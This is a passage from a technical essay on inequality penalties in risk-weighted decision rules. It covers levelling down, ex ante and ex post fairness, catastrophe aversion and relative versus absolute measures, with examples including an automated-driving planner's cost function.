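The limit for the standard deviation shrinks as more people are involved, and Rescher's effective average, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5, exceeds it for any group of more than five. If one person out of ten has no harm and the others each have a harm of 10, the mean is 9 and the standard deviation is 3, so the score is 10.5. If all ten have a harm of 10, the score is 10. Rescher's formula therefore favours harming the one person who was safe. The square of the limit, 1/(n − 1), is also Epstein and Segal's cap on the variance term in their quadratic function.

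No single limit on λ works for the variance, because the value of λ depends on the unit of harm. If someone's harm is more than 1/(2λ) below the mean, a small increase in it lowers the penalty by more than it raises the mean (see the discussion of Epstein and Segal's theorem). At a λ of 0.25, the rule therefore favours slightly harming anyone who is more than 2 units better off than the average. With harms of (0, 4, 4, 4), the cost is 3.75. Raising the unharmed person's harm to 1 lowers the cost to 3.67, but raising it to 4 increases the cost to 4. A variance penalty can therefore favour partial levelling down even when it opposes complete levelling down. Someone who tests a rule only by comparing unequal harms with perfectly equal ones could miss this fault.

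If harm has an upper bound, a safe λ exists for the variance as well. On a scale from 0 to 1, nobody's harm can be more than (n − 1)/n below the mean, so any λ up to n/(2(n − 1)) is safe. In a large group, this limit is just over a half.

A penalty can stay within these limits and still give equality serious weight. In the example from the beginning, the even distribution C ranks first once λ exceeds 0.4 for the mean absolute deviation, 0.25 for the pairwise difference or 1/3 for the standard deviation, all below the limits for four people. With the variance, C ranks first once λ exceeds 1/9, but the penalty favours levelling down from A or B only above 1/6, because the safest people in those distributions are 3 units below the mean.

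### Adding up gaps instead of averaging them

The limit on the pairwise difference stays at a half because the measure is an average. Temkin favoured adding up the gaps instead, arguing that it is worse for two people to have a complaint than for one. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, shows that adding up the gaps creates a serious problem for a pluralist.

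In his example, one person in a population of n has a well-being of 2 and everyone else has 1. Bringing the first person down to 1 lowers total well-being by one unit. It also removes n − 1 gaps of one unit each, and the number of gaps grows without limit as the population grows. To avoid favouring the change, a pluralist must give each unit of gap at most 1/(n − 1) of the weight of a unit of well-being. If the same weight has to work for populations of every size, it must be practically zero.

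Gustafsson notes that measures based on averages avoid the problem but give up the simple additive idea that attracted Temkin. They avoid it by giving less weight to each gap. With λ at its limit of a half, the mean plus λ times the pairwise difference gives each unit of gap 1/(n − 1) of the weight of a unit of harm to one person. So one person's complaint against another counts for less in a larger group, which is odd if complaints are what matter.

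Whether the penalty sums or averages the gaps makes no difference when every available action exposes the same people, because a designer can rescale λ to turn a sum into an average. The choice matters when a designer wants one fixed λ for scenes with three road users and scenes with thirty. With a sum of gaps, a λ that doesn't favour levelling down in the smaller scene could favour it in the larger one.

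### The Munich planner

In simulations, the driving planner from the Technical University of Munich gave equal weight to average risk and to the mean pairwise difference in risk. Equal weights correspond to a λ of 1, twice the limit.

Suppose three road users each face a risk of 0.04 and a fourth faces none. The average risk is 0.03 and the mean pairwise difference is 0.02, for a total of 0.05. If the fourth person's risk rises to 0.04, the average rises to 0.04 and the difference falls to zero, so the total falls to 0.04. In general, raising the lowest risk by a small amount t adds t/n to the average term and subtracts 2t/n from the equality term. At this λ, the incentive to raise a person's risk applies to roughly the safest quarter of the road users in a scene, not only to the safest person.

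Geisslinger and colleagues tried to prevent a similar problem elsewhere in their cost function. The full planner gives less weight to risks to people who are responsible for a dangerous situation, for example because they broke a traffic rule. The researchers limited that reduction so that the planner would never try to raise a responsible person's risk without any benefit. The equality term can still give the planner an incentive to raise people's risk in this way just because they are safe.

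This failure follows from the formula, but no one observed it in the simulations. Other terms also affect the choice of path. The worst-case term would penalise the change only if the greatest possible harm rose, and the terms for mobility and comfort could favour either path. The planner also rejects paths above a maximum acceptable risk when it has an alternative. In real traffic, moving closer to one person usually means moving away from another, so the planner is likely to consider few paths that raise one person's risk and leave every other risk unchanged.

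The survey-based weights in Geisslinger's later thesis avoid the problem because they correspond to a λ of about 0.23. The thesis's planner that minimised only the equality term could still favour an action that is worse for everyone, because it had no average term to penalise an increase in the lowest risk.

### Repairs

The simplest fix is to keep λ below the limit. This works well for the mean pairwise difference, whose limit depends on neither the unit of harm nor the number of people. But λ should be well below a half. At a half, the rank weight on the least harmed person is zero, so the rule would give no weight to injuring that person until someone else became the least harmed.

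Capping λ is less attractive for the standard deviation, because a penalty that is safe for a hundred people is very weak. For the variance, the designer has to set the cap for the largest gap that could arise. A cap based on typical cases may fail in an extreme one, where the penalty matters most.

Capping λ doesn't help a rule like the AVEthics one, which has no λ. Another repair is to exclude dominated actions before scoring the rest. An action is dominated if some alternative is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. This filter would have removed a10, and the AVEthics rule would then have chosen a5, which has the lowest cost of the remaining four actions. The check takes almost no computing time when the list of actions is short.

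However, an action can pass the filter by being only slightly better for one party. If a10 had left the automated car with a harm of 0.384 instead of 0.431, it would have been better for the car than a5 by 0.001. It would then have passed the filter and won with a cost of about 46.3, despite the injury to pedestrian 2. A stricter filter sorts the harms under each action from greatest to least and compares the sorted lists. It excludes an action if every harm in its list is at least as large as the harm in the same position in another action's list, and at least one is larger. This would exclude even the altered a10. The stricter filter treats people as interchangeable, as the four measures of spread already do.

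Even the stricter filter leaves the rule's underlying preference in place. Consider a rule with a λ of 1 on the pairwise difference and three possible actions:

| Harms | Total harm | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | 6 |
| 7, 5, 5, 5 | 22 | 6.5 |
| 6, 6, 0, 0 | 12 | 7 |

The third action dominates the first, so the filter removes the first. The rule then chooses the second, which spares person 2 one unit of harm but harms persons 3 and 4 by 5 units each and also makes person 1 worse off. Without the third action on the list, the rule would have chosen the first, so its choice depends on an action that it never selects. The filter helps guard against programming mistakes and badly chosen weights, but it is a poor substitute for a sensible λ.

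The contractarian rule of de Moura and colleagues departs from the most equal action whenever another action lowers the greatest harm without raising anyone else's. It therefore can't select an action that is worse for everyone than some available alternative. It can still leave someone needlessly harmed if that person isn't the worst off, because it doesn't account for reductions in smaller harms.

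A penalty could also count only deviations above the mean, since those belong to the people who suffer more than average. With absolute deviations this changes almost nothing, because the one-sided measure is always half of the mean absolute deviation. The limit on λ therefore doubles to n/(n − 1), and doubling λ restores the original rule.

Investment researchers studied one-sided squares because of a similar problem with financial risk. In *From Stochastic Dominance to Mean-Risk Models*, Ogryczak and Ruszczynski compare two ways of choosing among uncertain returns. Stochastic dominance ranks them by axioms about risk-averse preferences, while a mean-risk model trades the average return against a measure of risk. They point out that the two methods can disagree when the measure is the variance. A variance penalty can reject an investment that pays at least as much in every circumstance,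 because its returns vary more. Applied to well-being across people, the same penalty can reject an outcome that is at least as good for everyone, which is levelling down.

Ogryczak and Ruszczynski turned to semideviations, which count only results on the bad side of the average. For harm, the corresponding measure squares each distance above the mean, counts everyone else as zero, averages over all n people and takes the square root. Raising a safe person's harm by a small amount t raises the mean by t/n, which lowers the measure by at most t/n. For any λ up to 1, the fall in the penalty therefore can't outweigh the rise in the mean, whatever the number of people.

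In the example with ten people, where one has no harm and nine have 10, this one-sided measure is 0.95 and the ordinary standard deviation is 3. With a λ of 0.5, the score using the one-sided measure is 9.47. This is below the score of 10 for harming everyone equally, so the rule does not favour harming the tenth person as well.

Unlike the four ordinary measures, the one-sided measure also distinguishes between one person being harmed more than the rest and one person being harmed less. It is 1.5 for harms of (7, 3, 3, 3) and 0.87 for (1, 5, 5, 5). This is a good reason to prefer it if the penalty is mainly meant to protect people from being singled out for harm.

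Like any measure built on complaints against the average, it ignores inequality among people below the mean, so a rule based on it ranks harms of (10, 4, 1, 1) and (10, 3, 3, 0) equally. The mean pairwise difference also never favours an action that is worse for everyone if λ is below a half, and it is the better choice for someone who cares about equality throughout the group.

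## Equal chances of harm or equal results

Most of the penalties so far measure the spread of expected harms. These are forecasts, and people with identical forecasts can end up with very different results. Suppose a danger will cause one death on average between two people, Ann and Bob, and a fair coin settles the details. It could do so in three ways:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected harms (Ann, Bob) |
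|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed victim | Bob dies | Bob dies | 0, 1 |
| Coin toss | Bob dies | Ann dies | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shared fate | Neither dies | Both die | 0.5, 0.5 |

If death is scored as 1, a penalty on the spread of expected harms again favours the coin toss over the fixed victim and ranks the coin toss and the shared fate equally. Yet the coin toss always leaves one person dead and the other unharmed, the most unequal result possible. A penalty on the spread of results would rank the shared fate first, with the coin toss and the fixed victim tied behind it.

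Economists call inequality in prospects ex ante and inequality in results ex post. *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006) describes the intuitive ranking as shared fate first, then the coin toss, then the fixed victim. Neither a penalty on ex ante inequality nor a penalty on ex post inequality produces that order on its own.

### Diamond's coin toss

Diamond's 1967 objection to Harsanyi used a case like this. An impartial rule that averages the badness of possible outcomes can't prefer the coin toss to the fixed victim, because both end with one loser. But Bob has an obvious reason to prefer the coin toss, since it gives him a chance of escape that he wouldn't otherwise have.

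Critics objected that this reasoning would require endless coin tosses. Once the coin lands on heads, Ann's expected harm is 0 and Bob's is 1, which is the situation that called for a toss. A rule based only on current prospects would require another toss. Epstein and Segal answered that decisions may depend on the past, so one toss is enough. That works, but the rule then needs a record of the chances people have already had, which a list of hᵢ doesn't contain.

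Expected harms also depend on what the analyst knows. Suppose a chemical will kill the one person in a hundred who carries a certain gene. Without a genetic test, everyone's expected harm is 0.01 and there is no spread. After a test, the carrier's is 1 and everyone else's is 0. The mean pairwise difference rises from 0 to 0.02, so a penalty now applies even though the test doesn't change who dies.

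### The ex post reply

Fleurbaey's 2006 paper uses this dependence on ignorance to argue against Diamond. In its example, a device already holds the name of the person who will be spared. If the name is Ann, this is the fixed-victim case, and if it is Bob, an impartial judge should find the situation just as good or bad. Hiding the name can't matter, since the judge would reach the same verdict with either name. A coin is also such a device, because the way someone throws it determines how it lands, so the coin toss is no better than the fixed victim. The judge knows that exactly one person will die, and an omniscient observer could add only a name, which is irrelevant to an impartial judgment.

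Fleurbaey accepts that we would still object if Ann were spared because she was the niece of the king's butler. But if an earlier coin toss had picked Ann to be spared, harming Bob for certain would seem equivalent to tossing a coin now. This suggests that people who share Diamond's intuition are partly reacting to suspected favouritism. It doesn't refute Diamond, though, because the earlier toss removes the unfairness by giving Bob a chance of being spared, which is what Diamond recommended.

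In a later paper, *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) treats the disagreement as one about what the numbers include. If unfairness is itself a harm, as Broome holds, the figures should include the harm of being denied a fair chance, although someone has to put a number on it. If that number is 0.1, the total harm is 1.1 with a fixed victim and 1 with a coin toss, so even a plain sum favours the toss.

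### Averaging over results

The 2009 paper also criticises ex ante penalties for supporting actions that are sure to turn out badly. Suppose climate change will either harm people near the equator and benefit those near the poles, or do the reverse. Either way, the resulting distribution is much worse than without climate change. If everyone's expected well-being stays the same, a rule based only on prospects treats the change as harmless.

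The same thing can happen with harms to Ann and Bob. In the table below, lower scores are better, and the pairwise penalty has a λ of 0.25.

| | Heads | Tails | Mean plus pairwise penalty on expected harms | Expected average of squared harms | Fleurbaey's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed victim | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 3 | 8 | 2.83 |
| Coin toss | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 2 | 8 | 2.83 |
| Shared fate | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
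| Certain equal harm | 2.1, 2.1 | 2.1, 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.41 | 2.1 |

The pairwise rule ranks the coin toss above the certain equal harm. But however the coin lands, one person has a harm of 4 and the other has none, and that result scores 3 under the same formula. The rule therefore ranks the coin toss higher even though its result is certain to score worse than the equal harm.

Squaring each harm in each result avoids this problem, but it penalises risk even when nobody ends up worse off than anyone else. It therefore ranks the shared fate far below the certain equal harm, even though the shared fate gives both people a lower expected harm.

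Fleurbaey proposes the "expected equally distributed equivalent". For each possible outcome, the analyst finds the level of harm that would be as bad as that outcome if everyone bore it, then averages these levels, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. The table uses the square root of the average squared harm as the equal level. Harms of 0 and 4 are therefore equivalent to √8, or 2.83, for each person. Under the shared fate, everyone bears the same harm in each outcome, so the equal levels are 0 and 4, which average 2.

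Three requirements lead to this rule:

- Dominance. If one action's outcome is better than another's whatever happens, that action is better.
- Equal risks. If people always fare the same as one another under both of two actions, the action with lower expected harm for everyone is better.
- No risk. If the outcomes are certain, less harm for everyone is better.

The main step in the proof replaces every outcome with its equal level of harm. Dominance ensures that this doesn't affect the ranking. Everyone then faces the same gamble, so the requirement for equal risks is to compare expected values.

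The score m + λD is already the level of harm that would be equally bad if everyone suffered it, so an analyst can apply Fleurbaey's rule by calculating the score for each outcome and then averaging. With the pairwise penalty and a λ of 0.25, the four actions score 3, 3, 2 and 2.1, in the same order as before. The paper singles out a family of rank-weighted rules that includes this one for any λ below a half. If the order of people from most to least harmed is the same in every outcome, these rules depend only on expected harms, so, unlike a variance penalty on results, they never override what everyone would choose for themselves.

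Fleurbaey's rule has its own drawback. Suppose Bob bears a harm of 2 whatever happens, and Ann can either bear 2 for certain or take a fifty-fifty chance of 0 or 4. Ann's expected harm is 2 either way. But under the square-root version the gamble scores 2.29 and the certain harm scores 2, so the rule ranks the gamble as worse even though neither person objects to it. Under the pairwise version, the gamble would become acceptable if Bob's harm were 5, because Ann would then be better off than Bob in both outcomes.

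Fleurbaey regards this as a serious problem, because the people who face no further risk include everyone who has already died. How well past generations lived could then affect which risks the living should take. Leaving the dead out would make the evaluation depend on its timing. The paper also proves that there is no easy fix. A rule that satisfies dominance and respects a risk that a subgroup shares equally while everyone else's fate is fixed must be a weighted sum of expected harms, with no aversion to inequality.

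### A transfer principle for chances

Stefánsson's recent paper *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances* makes a case for equal chances. He compares Ahmed, who has a 50% chance of surviving the next year, with Bogart, who has a 66.7% chance. They would be equally well off if they survived, and their deaths would affect other people in the same way. A treatment can raise one person's chance by ten percentage points. Stefánsson thinks Ahmed should get it, because Bogart's better chance gives him a weaker claim.

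This rests on a transfer principle restricted to chances of survival. The principle requires only that, between people alike in all other relevant respects, an improvement of a given size should go to the one less likely to survive. It doesn't determine how to weigh a small gain for one person against a larger gain for another.

Even this weak principle conflicts with standard ex post views, including prioritarianism applied to results. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney. Exactly one will die whether the hospital gives it to a chosen patient or tosses a coin, so any impartial rule that averages the badness of results ranks the two options equally, while the transfer principle ranks the coin toss higher. Stefánsson argues that this should trouble prioritarians in particular, since they already think that people with lower well-being have stronger claims, and the same reasoning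 seems to apply to chances.

With a further assumption about adding up small benefits, the principle also supports rescuing identified people. In one example, a trapped miner will die unless he is rescued, and a rescue would leave him with the same 2% risk as his hundred colleagues. The same money could instead pay for safety measures that cut each colleague's risk from 2% to 1.02%. Either choice saves 0.98 lives on average, but the rescue leaves all 101 miners with equal risks. With a λ of 0.25, a pairwise penalty on expected harms would favour the rescue unless the safety measures could save more than about 1.48 lives on average. Someone who thinks the mine should simply save the most lives will count that against the penalty.

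Defenders of equal results can reply that the principle violates dominance, since in the kidney case the coin toss never produces a better result than choosing a patient. Stefánsson answers that dominance is doubtful as a rule for social choices, because it stops a planner from respecting people's different attitudes to risk. Suppose that either Ann or Bob must bear a harm of 5, and the other must take a fifty-fifty chance of a harm of 3 or 7. Ann likes risk and Bob hates it, so both want Ann to gamble. Whoever gambles, the harms will be either 3 and 5 or 7 and 5, so an impartial planner who accepts dominance must be indifferent about who does.

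This is a good argument if we can measure harm without asking people about gambles. On Harsanyi's scale the example can't arise, because a harm of 5 is by definition as bad for a person as an even chance of 3 or 7.

### Four kinds of spread

We can use variance to state exactly how inequality in prospects relates to inequality in results. If we pick a person at random and an outcome according to its probability, the harm to that person in that outcome has a total variance, which we can divide with the formula for variance within and between groups.

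If each person's possible harms form a group, the part within groups is the average individual risk, meaning how much a person's harm varies from outcome to outcome. The part between groups is the variance of people's expected harms, or ex ante inequality. If each outcome forms a group instead, the part within groups is ex post inequality, the variance across people in each outcome, averaged over outcomes. The part between groups is the variance of the group's average harm from outcome to outcome, or group risk. Both divisions add up to the same total, so

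ex post inequality − ex ante inequality = average individual risk − group risk

Gajdos and colleagues provide a case for checking this. Four passengers are on a sinking ship with a lifeboat built for two. The skipper, who will stay on the ship, can draw lots for the two places or let all four into the lifeboat, which would then have a 50% chance of sinking and drowning everyone in it. Each passenger has a 50% chance of dying either way. The table also includes a case in which the skipper picks two favourites, and a case with no lifeboat, in which each passenger swims with an independent 50% chance of survival.

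| | Average individual risk | Ex ante inequality | Ex post inequality | Group risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipper picks two | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Fair draw | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| All four board | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Each swims alone | 1/4 | 0 | 3/16 | 1/16 |

In every row the first two figures add up to 1/4, and so do the last two. For risks of death the total variance is always q(1 − q), where q is the average probability of dying. So if expected deaths stay the same, results can become more equal only if the risk to the group increases by the same amount. Gajdos and colleagues note that people who want to avoid catastrophes will favour the draw, while those who find it fairer to share a common fate will favour letting everyone board.

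Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, distinguishes the same four kinds of spread with examples from food safety, but measures them with Atkinson's formula instead of the variance. Contaminated milk might either kill everyone in an outbreak or kill no one, might kill scattered individuals, or might kill mainly the elderly. He argues that the relevant concern depends on the case. An analyst may care most about avoiding an outbreak if the worst result is death, but inequality between the people who fall ill and the rest may matter more if the worst result is a ruinous medical bill.

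Bovens also gives examples where concentrated risk is better than shared risk. A reliable admissions test is clearly better than an unreliable one, even though it gives weak applicants almost no chance and the unreliable test gives everyone a similar chance. If base-jumping and urban cycling kill equally many people, a government may reasonably spend its money on protecting cyclists, since the few base-jumpers chose their much larger risks. A penalty on ex ante inequality would get both cases wrong unless it accounted for merit and responsibility.

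### Why equal risks can mean larger death tolls

In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney proved that a preference for equal risks conflicts with aversion to catastrophe. Aversion to catastrophe means preferring a larger chance of fewer deaths to a smaller chance of more deaths when the expected number of deaths is the same.

Suppose n people face independent risks of death pᵢ, which add up to d expected deaths. Each person contributes pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to the variance of the death toll, so

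variance of toll = Σ pᵢ − Σ pᵢ² = d − Σ pᵢ²

The average of the squared risks equals the square of their mean, (d/n)², plus their variance Var(p). Multiplying by n gives Σ pᵢ² = d²/n + n Var(p), and therefore

variance of toll = d − d²/n − n Var(p)

Making the risks more equal lowers Var(p), which raises the variance of the toll.

With two people and one expected death, the effect is easy to see:

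| Risks | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Variance of toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.625 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Suppose society scores each death toll by how bad it is, with 0 for no deaths, b₁ for one and b₂ for two, and prefers risks with lower average scores. It prefers equal risks to a certain victim only if 0.5b₁ + 0.25b₂ is less than b₁, which means two deaths are less than twice as bad as one. It prefers one certain death to a 50% chance of two only if b₁ is less than 0.5b₂, which means two deaths are more than twice as bad as one. No scores satisfy both conditions, so a society that ranks risks this way cannot have both preferences.

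The same conflict arises in larger groups. Suppose people's risks are independent. Moving an amount t of risk from a person at p to a person at a lower risk q then raises the chance that both die by t(p − q − t), and raises the chance that neither dies by the same amount. For example, treating Ahmed instead of Bogart raises the chance that both die from 11.7% to 13.3%.

However, the conflict hardly matters for small independent risks. If a thousand people face one expected death between them, the variance of the toll is 0.999 when everyone has the same risk and 0.99 when a hundred of them share all the risk equally. A large toll is more likely when deaths tend to occur together. *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (Linnerooth-Buyer, 1993) compares three dangers that each give a thousand people a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. In the first, the risks are independent, and the variance of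 the toll is 0.999. In the second, there is a 10% chance that everyone will face an independent 1% risk, and the variance is 9.99. In the third, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone will die, and the variance is 999.

Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) make a related criticism in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*. They argue that Keeney's assumption of independence limits the result's relevance to real catastrophes, and they derive conditions under which greater equality and stronger correlation between two risks make a situation more catastrophic. Sometimes equality has no effect on the toll. In the hurricane example, splitting the budget equalises risks without making a catastrophe more likely, because fifty people die with probability x/2 whether the government splits its budget or protects one city.

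It isn't obvious that society should be averse to catastrophe. Linnerooth-Buyer reports the objection that such an aversion means valuing lives differently depending on whether people die together or separately, and that officials should save as many lives as they can. Surveys don't settle whether people have this aversion, and Rheinberger and Treich, in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, found more evidence against it than for it.

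### Shared fates

Fishburn's *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (1984) later examined which combinations of such concerns are consistent. Its six axioms apply to two people exposed to a public hazard, and concern how to distribute a given number of expected deaths over four possibilities: neither dies, only the first dies, only the second dies, or both die. The axioms can't all hold together, so Fishburn identified the largest sets that can, first for rankings in general and then for rankings that maximise expected utility.

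Fishburn and Straffin (1989), in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation*, compared whole distributions of deaths instead of starting with separate scores for equality and death tolls. They found the exact condition under which only individual risks and the distribution of tolls matter. Suppose two groups of equal size swap companions, so that each gives up some probability of dying alongside one set of people for the same probability of dying alongside another. The swap changes neither anyone's risk nor the chance of any toll. The condition is that society has a complete and continuous ranking and is indifferent to every such swap.

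Gajdos and colleagues reject the condition because it also ignores how many other people die with each victim. In their example, five workers cover four shifts. Each shift has a one-in-eight chance of an accident that kills everyone present, and there is at most one accident. The table shows who works each shift under three schedules.

| Schedule | Shift 1 | Shift 2 | Shift 3 | Shift 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
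| X | 1 | 1 | 2, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Y | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 4, 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 5 | 3 |

Under every schedule, workers 1, 4 and 5 each have a 1/4 chance of dying, and workers 2 and 3 each have a 1/8 chance. There is always a 1/2 chance of no deaths, a 1/4 chance of one and a 1/4 chance of three, so all four terms in the variance identity are also the same. But under X, worker 1 bears the entire 1/4 risk of dying alone, while under Z, workers 1 and 3 bear 1/8 each. Gajdos and colleagues therefore consider Z better than X. They also consider Z better than Y because it spreads the risk of dying in a group of three more evenly. Whether X or Y is better depends on how much the risk of dying alone matters compared with the risk of dying in a group.

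Their alternative condition requires indifference only when the two sets of companions are the same size. The ranking can then depend on each person's probability of dying in a group of exactly one, two, three and so on. This takes more data, but a manageable amount. For thirty people, individual risks and tolls require 59 numbers, the new condition requires 871, and a full list of who might die with whom requires more than a billion.

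Part of this concern may belong in the harm estimates. If dying alone is worse for the person who dies, as Gajdos and colleagues suggest when they discuss soldiers on patrol, a complete hᵢ would already include it. But that would not explain why Z is better than X, since the total risk of dying alone is the same under both. Preferring Z requires a separate concern for how evenly people bear that risk. Who dies together can also matter. It is worse for both parents of a child to die together than for two unrelated people to, and none of these rules accounts for that unless it distinguishes families.

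### What a rule would have to include

The coin toss and the shared fate have the same expected harms, 0.5 and 0.5, so no formula that uses only the hᵢ can tell them apart. To respond to anything besides ex ante inequality, an analyst needs the probabilities of whole outcomes, including who suffers harm at the same time as whom. The simplest rule that covers most of the concerns is

cost = m + λ₁ (ex ante inequality) + λ₂ (ex post inequality) + λ₃ (group risk)

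In the lifeboat case, the rule gives the fair draw a penalty of 0.5 + λ₂/4 and letting everyone board a penalty of 0.5 + λ₃/4. If λ₂ and λ₃ are equal, it ranks the two options equally. To rank one above the other, anyone who includes both terms has to decide which matters more.

A rule of this form can avoid Keeney's conflict because it depends on more than the number of deaths. With two people and one expected death, it ranks equal independent risks above a known person's certain death, and that above a 50% chance of two deaths, whenever λ₃ is between λ₁ + λ₂ and 2λ₁ + λ₂. For example, λ₁ = 0.2, λ₂ = 0.1 and λ₃ = 0.4 satisfy this condition. If λ₁ is zero, no value of λ₃ does, and the rule can't avoid the conflict.

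The group-risk term needs the same caution as other variance penalties. Suppose Ann and Bob either both escape harm or both suffer a harm of 4, with equal probability. Raising each person's harm in the good outcome from 0 to 1 lowers group risk from 4 to 2.25 and raises mean harm by 0.5, so hurting them both improves the score if λ₃ is above about 0.29. Scoring each death toll by a function that rises ever more steeply avoids this, because every extra death makes the score worse.

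Gajdos and colleagues account for shared fates by adding a third part to the separate scores for individual risks and death tolls. For each group size, this part measures how unequally people bear the risk of dying in a group of that size, using a function that satisfies the transfer principle. It then weights the results by group size.

Fleurbaey objects to mixing ex ante and ex post terms because the mixture has the drawbacks of both. With any positive λ₁, the coin toss ranks above the fixed victim, although an impartial judge would find their results equally bad. An analyst who accepts dominance can set λ₁ to zero and count the denial of a fair chance as a harm to the person denied it. Keeping λ₁ positive requires specifying when to measure people's chances, because the toss makes them equal only until the coin lands.

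## Rescaled harm, safety in place of harm, and who is counted

The variance, the mean absolute deviation and the mean pairwise difference are each the same whether two people bear harms of 0 and 2 or of 100 and 102. Economists who study incomes usually compare the gap with the average, so a £2 difference counts as large when the average is £3 and as almost nothing when it is £1 million. The two approaches can give different answers about which of two actions spreads harm more evenly.

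### Absolute and relative measures

A measure of inequality is absolute if it depends only on the differences between people, and relative if it depends only on the ratios. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), the Gini coefficient and the Atkinson index are all relative. To calculate the Atkinson index for incomes, one finds the income that, if everyone received it, would be as good for society as the actual distribution, and divides the amount by which it falls short of the mean by the mean.

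The table shows what happens to action A when everyone's harm doubles, and when everyone bears 6 extra units.

| | A: 6, 6, 0, 0 | Doubled: 12, 12, 0, 0 | 6 added: 12, 12, 6, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Variance | 9 | 36 | 9 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Mean pairwise difference | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Coefficient of variation | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
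| Gini coefficient | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm called relative measures "rightist" and absolute ones "leftist", as *Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation* (2018) notes. If all incomes double, the rich gain more money than the poor, so inequality rises, but only on an absolute measure.

Relative measures are convenient for incomes because converting pounds to euros doesn't change them. But Maguire and Sheriff (2011), in *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis*, point out that these measures also stay the same when everyone can buy twice as much.

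Risk analysts have a different reason to like ratios. They often estimate a risk by multiplying a person's exposure by an uncertain figure for how dangerous the pollutant is. If that figure is double its true value, every estimated risk is doubled too, which distorts an absolute measure of inequality but not a relative one. Partly for this reason, Levy, Chemerynski and Tuchmann (2006), in *Incorporating concepts of inequality and inequity into health benefits analysis*, concluded that either kind of measure could be appropriate, depending on the context.

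### What a relative penalty does to a5 and a10

In the AVEthics simulation, action a10 was worse than a5 for all four road users. It is also less equal than a5 on all four absolute measures, but more equal on the relative ones. The coefficient of variation falls from about 1.30 under a5 to 0.77 under a10, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.83 to 0.53. Hitting the second pedestrian raises the mean harm by 85% but the standard deviation by only 10%, so the spread shrinks as a share of the mean.

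That describes the ratios correctly, but whether it leads to a bad decision depends on how the rule uses the relative measure. Multiplying the coefficient of variation by the mean gives the standard deviation, so minimising m × (1 + λ × coefficient of variation), where m is the mean, is the same as minimising the mean plus λ times the standard deviation. That rule favours a5 at every λ. Adding λ times the coefficient of variation directly to the mean is riskier, because the rule then favours a10 once λ exceeds about 2.3.

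An added relative penalty can even favour harming everyone equally. Giving each person a small extra harm t raises the mean, m, by t and leaves the gaps between people unchanged, so the index, and with it the penalty, falls by a fraction of about t/m. This fall outweighs the rise in the mean whenever the penalty is larger than the mean. For A, with the Gini coefficient, this happens once λ exceeds 4.5. If the harms are risks of death that average 0.001, with the same Gini coefficient of 0.67, a λ of 0.0015 is enough. An absolute penalty can favour levelling down, but never an equal addition to everyone's harm, because the addition leaves the penalty unchanged.

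### Measuring safety instead of harm

Many harms have an upper limit, and an analyst can describe them by how far each person falls below it. If H is the greatest possible harm, a person with harm h has safety H − h. A 0.1% risk of death, for example, is a 99.9% chance of survival. Restating the numbers changes nothing for the people concerned, and it doesn't change the absolute measures either, because

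(H − hᵢ) − (H − hⱼ) = hⱼ − hᵢ

The gaps keep their size and only change sign. Relative measures do change, because the mean they divide by is now H − m. Suppose two policies leave two people with these risks:

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of death | 0.001, 0.0002 | 0.003, 0.001 |
| Gap between them | 0.0008 | 0.002 |
| Gini coefficient of the risks | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Chances of survival | 0.999, 0.9998 | 0.997, 0.999 |
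| Gini coefficient of survival | 0.0004 | 0.001 |

Y is more equal in risks of death, since one person's risk is three times the other's, compared with five times in X. X is more equal in chances of survival and is also safer for both people. An analyst who used the Gini coefficient of the risks would therefore give Y credit for equality achieved only by multiplying the safer person's risk by five and the other's by three.

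The risks under X come from an example in *Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice* (Sheriff and Maguire, 2020), which discusses an objection by the risk analyst Louis Cox. The example compares risks of 0.001 and 0.0002 with risks of 1 and 0.2. The ratio is five to one in both cases, so a relative measure of inequality gives the same value when one person faces certain death as when both are almost sure to live.

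Switching to survival chances removes that problem but makes the index hard to interpret. Everyone's chance of survival is close to 1, so the index is close to zero, although the differences in risk may matter a great deal. Maguire and Sheriff compare these survival chances to the wealth of billionaires who differ by a few dollars.

### What a consistent measure must look like

Erreygers (2009), in *Can a single indicator measure both attainment and shortfall inequality?*, derived two measures that work for both attainment and shortfall, one related to the Gini coefficient and the other to the coefficient of variation. In the later literature they appear as the absolute Gini, which is proportional to the mean pairwise difference, and the variance, each adjusted for the range of the scale.

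Lambert and Zheng (2011), in *On the consistent measurement of attainment and shortfall inequality*, required only that one distribution have more inequality of harm than another exactly when it has more inequality of safety, even if the two figures differ. They proved that no relative measure meets this condition, and neither do the known compromises between relative and absolute measures.

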